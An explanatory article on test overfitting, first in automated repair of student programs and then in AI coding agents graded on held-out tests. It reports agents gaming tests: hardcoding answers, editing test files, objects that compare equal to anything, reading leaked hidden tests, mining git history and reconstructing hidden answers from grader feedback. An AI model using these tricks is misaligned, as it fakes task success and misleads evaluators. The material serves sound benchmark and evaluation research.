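The six assignments were short, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines. They included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables. Students could submit as often as they liked to an autograder that reported only how many tests ran and how many passed. From the saved submissions, the researchers collected 998 faulty versions, each of which passed at least one test in a set and failed another.

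| | Instructor's tests | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The task description | The code of the reference solution |
| Choice of inputs | The instructor divided the possible inputs into kinds and took one of each | A tool called KLEE looked for inputs that together take every branch, and the researchers filled the gaps |
| Tests per assignment | 6 to 9 | 6 to 10 |
| Faulty versions they identify | 778 | 845 |

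In the main experiment, the repair tools could use the instructor's tests, and the generated ones were held out. Each tool tried to repair each of the 778 programs 20 times with a quarter of the instructor's tests, 20 times with half, 20 times with three quarters and 20 times with all of them, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg found at least one repair for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%.

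Every repair passed all the tests its tool had been given. On the held-out tests, the median repair passed 75% for both GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, so at least half of the repairs failed at least one held-out test. The average repair passed 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. For a third tool, AE, the median was 50%.

Some of these failures were already in the student's program, so they don't show that the repair did damage. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared each program before and after repair. The more visible tests a program had passed before repair, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to break it. Smith and colleagues conclude that both tools help poor programs and endanger good ones, but their GenProg results show the opposite trend. GenProg's repairs broke more than they fixed in programs that had passed less than 75% of the visible tests, and they improved better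 programs very little.

### What each set missed

The median assignment shows why it matters that the two test sets came from different sources. One student's program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg, guided this time by the generated tests, produced the first function below, rewritten here in Python. The second function is a made-up program that doesn't account for ties.

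```python
def repaired(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b: return a
    if b < a: return c
    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a: return b
    if a < c < b: return c

def strict(a, b, c):
    if b < a < c or c < a < b: return a
    if a < b < c or c < b < a: return b
    return c
```

| Program | Instructor's 7 tests passed | Generated 6 tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Student's faulty program | 6 | 5 |
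| `repaired` | 5 | 6 |
| `strict` | 7 | 5 |

The instructor used the numbers 2, 6 and 8 in all six orders, plus (9, 9, 9). None of these inputs has exactly two equal numbers, so `strict` passes them all. The generated tests include (0, 0, 1), on which `strict` returns 1 instead of 0, but they cover only three of the six orders of three different numbers. Whenever the first number is larger than the second, `repaired` returns the third, which is right for the generated input (2, 0, 1) but wrong for the instructor's (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2).

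KLEE only had to generate enough inputs to take every branch of the reference solution, so its tests can miss mistakes in programs that branch differently, just as tests with high coverage missed mistakes on AtCoder. A person who writes tests from the task description thinks of the cases it mentions and may forget others. A program that passes one set of tests can therefore still fail the other.

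With a different random seed, GenProg repaired the same program by adding a final `return c`. This repair is correct on every input, because if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median, although the paper describes the program's checks for equal numbers as incorrect. Both this repair and the earlier one, which was worse than the student's program, passed every test GenProg had.

### Better tests, smaller repairs and votes

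Repairs guided by the instructor's tests did far better on the generated tests than repairs guided by generated tests did on the instructor's tests. Smith and colleagues say that where the tests came from had the largest effect in their study. But the two groups of repairs were also judged on different tests, so part of the difference may come from the instructor's tests being harder to pass.

Repairs also passed more held-out tests when they were guided by all of the instructor's tests rather than a quarter of them. The trend was weak but very unlikely to be due to chance, and a good deal of overfitting remained even with the full set.

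GenProg removes edits that a repair doesn't need, on the theory that a small change is less likely to contain special cases for the tests. When the researchers switched this step off, the repairs did no worse. Even a very small repair can be wrong, such as deleting the Sunday line from `ticket`.

They also tried combining repairs. If a tool had found at least three for the same program, they ran all of them on each input and took the most common output. If each repair were right on 75% of inputs and the repairs made their mistakes independently, a vote among three would be right about 84% of the time, and a vote among nine about 95%.

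Voting hardly helped in the experiment. The only statistically significant gain was for TrpAutoRepair's repairs guided by generated tests, and it was negligible. Repairs that start from the same faulty program and pass the same tests tend to share their mistakes. The majority vote on AtCoder worked better because it drew on hundreds of programs by different people, most of them correct.

### Students overfitted too

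Each faulty version came with its author's final submission, so the study could compare the tools with the students. The students' final programs also passed the instructor's tests more often than the held-out ones. The median student did slightly better than either tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On average, the students did better than both tools according to the paper's text, but GenProg did slightly better according to a figure caption. The students' results varied much more than the tools' results.

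The abstract's conclusion that automated repair does no worse than novices is generous, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal. The comparison also covers only the repairs that the tools made, and each tool failed to repair about 40% of the programs.

The students never saw the instructor's tests, only their own scores, and they could submit as many times as they liked. A repair tool also works mainly from passes and failures, although it can connect each failure to the code that ran. Students and repair tools can both overfit without seeing the expected outputs, just as students in the database course could try four labels in turn and watch the mark.

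### Objections and later research

The most obvious objection is that the programs are small, so tools that copy code from the program they are repairing have little to choose from in 20 lines. Smith and colleagues tested this concern by giving the tools more code to copy, but the tools neither repaired more programs nor overfitted less. They accept that their results may not hold for large programs. The errors are also beginners' errors, and many of the 998 versions must be successive drafts by the same students, so they vary less than 998 unrelated programs would.

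Later research does not suggest that testing on small programs had exaggerated the problem. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study by Qi and colleagues in which 92% to 98% of the repairs by three tools were overfitted. It also cites a 2018 study that found a share of 73% to 81% on two collections of C programs, one of them the Davis students' programs.

Some of the repairs Qi and colleagues examined didn't pass the tests they were supposed to pass. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), some of the grading scripts checked only a weak substitute for the correct output. The tests for PHP, a programming language, relied partly on the repaired interpreter to determine whether it had passed. The six assignments at Davis didn't have these problems.

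The other weakness is that each assignment has 6 to 10 held-out tests, which can miss mistakes just as the visible ones do, so the true share of wrong repairs is probably higher. The two sets also seem less independent than their inputs suggest, because both relied on the instructor's program. The autograder compared students' outputs with that program's outputs, and the generated tests came from it. A mistake in the program would probably have given both sets the same wrong answer.

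Smith and colleagues recommended that future studies hold back some tests, including tests that run the same code as those that expose the bug. Another study at the time had judged repairs only on tests that never ran the repaired lines, so it did not check for the damage a repair is most likely to do.

Held-out tests can't prove a repair correct, so researchers also began to compare repairs with the developer's fix. Requiring identical code rejects some correct repairs. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 repairs judged correct were written differently from the developer's. Nafis (2026) points out in *Decided or Open?* that many repairs pass all the tests, differ from the developer's fix and never get a human review, so nobody knows whether they are correct. Studies often count these repairs as wrong by convention, and that choice can determine which tool appears better.

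Nafis also found an easy way to look for false negatives. Language models sometimes reproduce the developer's fix word for word, and the copy has to pass if the fix lies within the code that the model replaced. In an archive of Java repairs, on bugs where two models had both produced copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failing, compared with only 2.5% of the other model's. Comparing the two models using those records would have been unfair to GPT-4.

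*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that overfitting is a built-in limit of repair without a full specification, and that better tests can't remove it. This argument concerns what tests can guarantee, but the Davis experiment shows that the choice of tests still affects how often repairs go wrong.

### Repairs by language models

Program repair tools now mostly use language models instead of random search, but the gap between results on visible and held-out tests remains. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used 449 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. For each one, a model wrote a repair and, separately, a test based on the report. The model's test was visible, and the developers' own tests were hidden.

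| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs that passed the visible test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Share failing after the model revised its work | 25.5% | 35.9% |

The last row includes tasks where the repair at first failed the visible test and the model then revised the repair or the test, for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, 22 more repairs passed the visible test after revision, but about two thirds of those failed the hidden tests. Revision also spoiled some correct repairs, so Claude solved only four more tasks overall. One report was about inconsistent single and double quotes, and the model chained three text replacements together just to satisfy the visible test.

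A model had written the visible tests and may have misread the report when writing some of them. When the models received the developers' tests for the reported problem, and only the tests of existing features stayed hidden, the shares fell to 5.8% and 11.3%. This fits the 2015 finding that the origin of the visible tests matters, although the remaining hidden tests may also have been easier to pass. The rates in the Davis experiment were higher, at one half or more, but the programs, tests and tools differ too much for the comparison to measure progress. Both models are also old now.

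The tasks came from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that grades repairs with hidden tests. Wrong repairs can pass these tests too, and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites an analysis in which they had raised reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points on average. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), software engineering researchers typically separate such repairs from correct ones, while work aimed at the AI community reports only how many passed.

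## AI coding agents graded on tests they have not seen

A coding agent works much like a student who has a copy of the public tests. It writes a program, runs the tests it can see, reads the errors and tries again, sometimes for hours. Its graders can hold some tests back, as Smith and colleagues did with the repair tools, and compare the share of tasks on which the agent's program passes the visible tests with the share on which it also passes the held-out tests. The first share minus the second, in percentage points, is the visible-to-held-out gap.

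### What a gap of four points contains

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Agents had ten minutes per problem and worked in a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a testing script and a file of test cases with their answers. The researchers had removed 30% of the test cases, up to 10 per problem, without telling the agents. An agent could edit every file in the folder, so it could copy the answers into its program or change the tests.

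Nine of the problems had faulty tests. For the other 145, the researchers sorted the programs by their approach to passing the tests. The table shows the results for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, converted from percentages to numbers of programs.

| | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
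| Hardcoded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rule of thumb | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Claude Code passed the visible tests on 70 problems (48.3%), and on 64 of those (44.1% of all problems) it also passed the held-out tests, a gap of about 4 points. Of the six programs that passed only the visible tests, two were honest attempts with an algorithm that was too slow, one contained hardcoded answers, and three used a rule of thumb, such as solving small inputs properly and always printing 0 for large ones.

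The gap therefore counts six programs when only one contained copied answers. It also misses programs that it should perhaps count. Two of the three hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests, because the agent had memorised only some of the answers, and three rules of thumb passed everything. (The paper's text says that all three hardcoded programs failed the visible tests, but its table shows one that passed them.)

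Across all 154 problems and three agents, 14 programs passed only the visible tests. Seven of them were reward hacking, the usual term in AI research for earning a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Three used rules of thumb, and four were honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) states more generally that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Its researchers had a language model read each program and flag it only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers, much as Kratzke read his students' programs for suspicious patterns.

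The size of the drop on held-out data is more informative than whether a drop occurs. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, including runs without hacking. The median drop was much larger for hacked runs. However, the judge that labelled the runs had seen the held-out scores, so the paper treats the difference only as a check that its labels make sense.

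### Held-out tests against a language-model judge

Gabor and colleagues report that held-out tests added very little to a language-model judge. The judge classifies a program as a hack, a rule of thumb or an honest attempt, based on the problem statement and the finished program. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 as the judge raised one false alarm and missed none of the confirmed cases, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes. The researchers then dropped held-out tests from their larger comparison of models.

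The evidence for this is thin, with 12 confirmed cases. People mainly reviewed programs that a judge or a test had flagged, and spot-checked a few others. A program with a hack that every method missed would be counted as legitimate.

The held-out tests were also a weak comparison for the judge. The researchers drew them at random from the same test cases as the visible ones, so neither set covered cases the benchmark's creators had overlooked. The rebuilt contest tests described earlier would have been a stronger comparison. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having a strong model write more thorough tests first.

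Contest programs are also short enough for a judge to read in full. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on changes to large software projects. In one case the judge accepted a program because the agent had explained the program's wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility".

Held-out tests still have the practical advantage that they take few resources to run. No hardcoded program passed all the tests on a sound problem, so a grader could run the held-out tests first and send only some programs to a judge. That filter would let the successful rules of thumb through.

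### Large programs and features that don't fit together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each program, the gap is the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. Each visible test checks one feature, while each held-out test combines several. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test may need all three in one query.

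The study reports 2,046 runs, although its breakdown by agent adds up to 1,912. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them passed almost every visible test, and their held-out scores varied widely. These are three of the programs:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
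| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database whose features work only separately | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

Codex made the first program by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This "compiler" looks up each test by its hash and prints the stored output. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. The software around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real one.

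The agent that built the database had written separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare, yet they call the whole difference between visible and held-out test results the "reward hacking gap". They argue that an honest program should have no gap, because the held-out tests check only what the task description requires. But combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so their finding that weaker models have larger gaps may only mean that weaker models write worse software.

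The gap was larger on longer tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more time to revise did not reliably close the gap.

Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that could write the program but lacks the feedback to do so, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

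### Tests that contradict the task

On the nine EvilGenie problems with faulty tests, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice. Some of these tests accepted only one arbitrary output out of several valid ones, so a program without hardcoded answers had almost no chance of passing.

Zhong and colleagues deliberately changed the tests for 349 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. In one version, they made a single expected output wrong, such as 3 where the task required 2. In the other, they added a test with a different expected result for the same input as an existing test. They told the agents to follow the task description, not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found a flawed one. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions,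 so the pass rate measures cheating without a judge or held-out tests.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks whose tests expected one wrong output and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems whose tests expected one wrong output. Some agents edited the test file. Others wrote an object that compares as equal to any text, or a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time.

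The researchers then varied what the agents could do with the tests on the software tasks:

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Honest work on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | Best, with read-only |
| Read only | Lower, mainly for models that edit tests | About as good as with full access |
| Hidden | Close to zero | Worse |

Hiding the tests was bound to reduce cheating here, since an agent can hardly fit its program to a wrong answer it has never seen. The few programs that still passed seem to have been written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. Hiding the tests therefore removed the opportunity to cheat without changing the agents' tendency to do so. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which was the main way models such as Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, but agents could still write special cases for particular tests or use objects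 that compare equal to everything.

Letting agents resubmit after a failure had a similar trade-off. Averaged over eight models, it raised the pass rate on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Letting agents stop and report that a task needed a person worked better for some models. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

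The prompt's wording also affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, so a cheating rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

The cheating rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models on 100 tasks from each of the two earlier benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. Most EvilGenie problems have an honest solution, which stronger models may find more often.

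### What an honest agent loses when the tests are hidden

Visible tests also show an agent what to build. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asks agents to write a whole software project from a description, with the tests hidden. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could see all the tests, its pass rate rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of projects that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The researchers graded the projects with the same tests, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from understanding the task better and how much from fitting the code to the tests.

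*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives one reason for such gains. In its experiments, an agent handled a series of requests on the same project, and in one version the tests for earlier requests stayed there. Those tests protected working features from damage and revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed. If a hidden test calls a function by a name that the description never mentions, a correct program that uses a different name fails. The agent can't avoid this kind of false negative by programming well.

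Telling an agent only whether it passed or failed can recover part of the loss. In *BackendForge* (2026), agents build services that run on a server. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 7 of 56 tasks when it could ask a hidden checker whether its service passed, without seeing any tests, and 2 when it could not. On one task it gave up after the ninth failure, although it had checks left.

Pass-or-fail feedback alone can still lead to overfitting, as it did for the students at Davis. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), which reports the same experiment with model-written tests as Ahmed and colleagues, also describes a version in which those tests were hidden and the model was told only whether its repair had passed. Fewer repairs then passed the model-written tests, but slightly fewer passed the developers' tests too, and the share of overfitted repairs stayed high.

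### Hidden tests left within reach

If an agent reads the held-out tests and fits its program to both sets, the program passes both, so the gap is zero and doesn't show that the agent read them. To measure how often agents would do this, Roth and colleagues put the official solution and the held-out tests for 89 tasks in a folder named "admin" inside the agent's workspace and installed software that recorded every access.

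The experiment covered five models under five prompts, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. Without a warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files on 34.5% of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, a hint about an information leak cut it to 5.7%, and an instruction to stay away from solution and test files cut it to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files on 47.7% of tasks without a warning and 59.8% with the general request, and still did so on 16.3% after the explicit ban.

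Roth and colleagues consider the general request the most realistic case, because benchmark designers can forbid cheating but can't name a leak they don't know about. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because the note in the folder explains what the files are for but, in the text printed in the paper, doesn't forbid reading them. Claude Opus 5 read the tests on one such task, admitted it in its final report and offered to start again without them. In a clearer case, the model GLM-5.2 had been explicitly told not to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that it could still run the solution script because running a file is not reading it.

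Published benchmarks have had real leaks of this kind. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The most common weakness was a project's git history, the stored record of its past changes, which in some tasks still contained the official fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, the audit found these rates:

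| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The researchers didn't give all models the same access to the network and the history, so they present the figures as descriptions of the runs rather than properties of the models. Language-model judges gave the verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on the exact label for 31, and the judges gave the same label for all 31.

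Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had violated the rules on 12 of those 13. The pass rates alone would have made the newer model look worse. The leaks were also harder to close than they seemed, because the same information could remain available through another route after a repair blocked the recorded one. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend having agents attempt repaired tasks from scratch and auditing the new passes too.

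### Three scores for one model

Graders who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. Suppose an agent solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four of seven) if the grader discards the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, a more elaborate version of the contestant's program that crashes if a hidden number is large. In another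 task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This suits a contest, where a cheat hasn't earned the points, but it can make an estimate of ability too low, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheats as successes gives credit for finding holes in the test, which is not the skill METR set out to measure. Discarding cheating runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which explains its very wide interval.

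METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR judged after an investigation published in August 2026 that the agents' main goal in one evaluation seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

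### Tests that the model met in training

Unlike an olympiad, a benchmark usually keeps the same tasks for years, and developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the bug report, the fix and the hidden tests, even though the agent can't open those tests while it works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, and the company's audit found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but the company's 2026 audits found many faulty tests in both benchmarks.

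Contamination is harder to catch than hardcoding. A hardcoded table of answers fails on new inputs, but a fix memorised from training data is a correct program, so it passes the visible tests, the held-out tests and any others the grader adds. Comparing visible and held-out scores won't detect it, and neither will reading the code. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model could repair an unfamiliar bug equally well.

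An agent with internet access can also look up the fix while it works. Luo and colleagues cite an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, in which Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported rates of 57% for looking up the published solution and 9% for searching the git history. Cutting off the network prevents the lookup, but the model can still use what it remembers.

Contamination and lookups make rising scores hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from the leaks that Luo and colleagues found, although their runs are not necessarily the ones behind these scores. The most direct remedy is to use tasks that are newer than the model, as Xie and colleagues did with recent Codeforces problems, but each new model then requires newer tasks.

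### Hundreds of attempts

A student might submit a program 20 times, while an agent can submit hundreds of times, and each reply carries some information about the hidden tests. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) gives an upper limit of log<sub>2</sub>(F) bits for a reply that can take one of F values, and the limits for all the replies add up.

A pass or fail result reveals at most one bit, so a contestant needs up to 20 submissions to find a hidden number between one and a million. A score with 1,000 possible values reveals at most about 10 bits. Over 400 submissions, the limit is about 4,000 bits, enough to specify 200 such numbers. An agent will normally learn far less, but the total limit grows with every submission.

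*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, describes an agent that reconstructed hidden answers from the grader's feedback. The agent had to predict measurements of the flow behind a cylinder, and the grader returned the size of the error for each case. If a guess of 10 has an error of 3, the hidden value is 7 or 13, and a second guess shows which. The agent treated the errors as equations in the same way, though the real task must have been more complicated, since the agent needed more than 400 submissions.

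Allowing many attempts also rewards luck. In another case, an agent's best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, while its average was 484. With that many attempts, the guessing program from the Marmoset section would almost certainly pass its group of five tests at least once.

EdgeBench responded with measures similar to those used in programming contests and courses. It limited the number of submissions, imposed waiting times, combined or reduced feedback that could reveal answers, and graded programs that use randomness on several hidden random seeds. The researchers acknowledge that these controls don't stop every attack of this kind.

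Most agents don't repeatedly adjust their work to a score from hidden answers when they have the chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a tool that scored their work against the hidden answers as often as they liked. The researchers flagged a run if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeat calls came after it had edited files but run no code. They flagged 210 of 4,800 runs, or 4.4%. Most of these were on one task, estimating the distances of galaxies, where agents called the tool up to 111 times in a single run.

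Removing the flagged runs hardly changed average results. For one model, the combined score fell from 0.923 to 0.922, still far above its 0.822 without the tool. A strict cap on tool calls would also have affected honest runs. Depending on the model and task, 8% to 22% of runs called the tool five times or more. In the published breakdown for the model that scored 0.923, the researchers flagged fewer than half of these runs.
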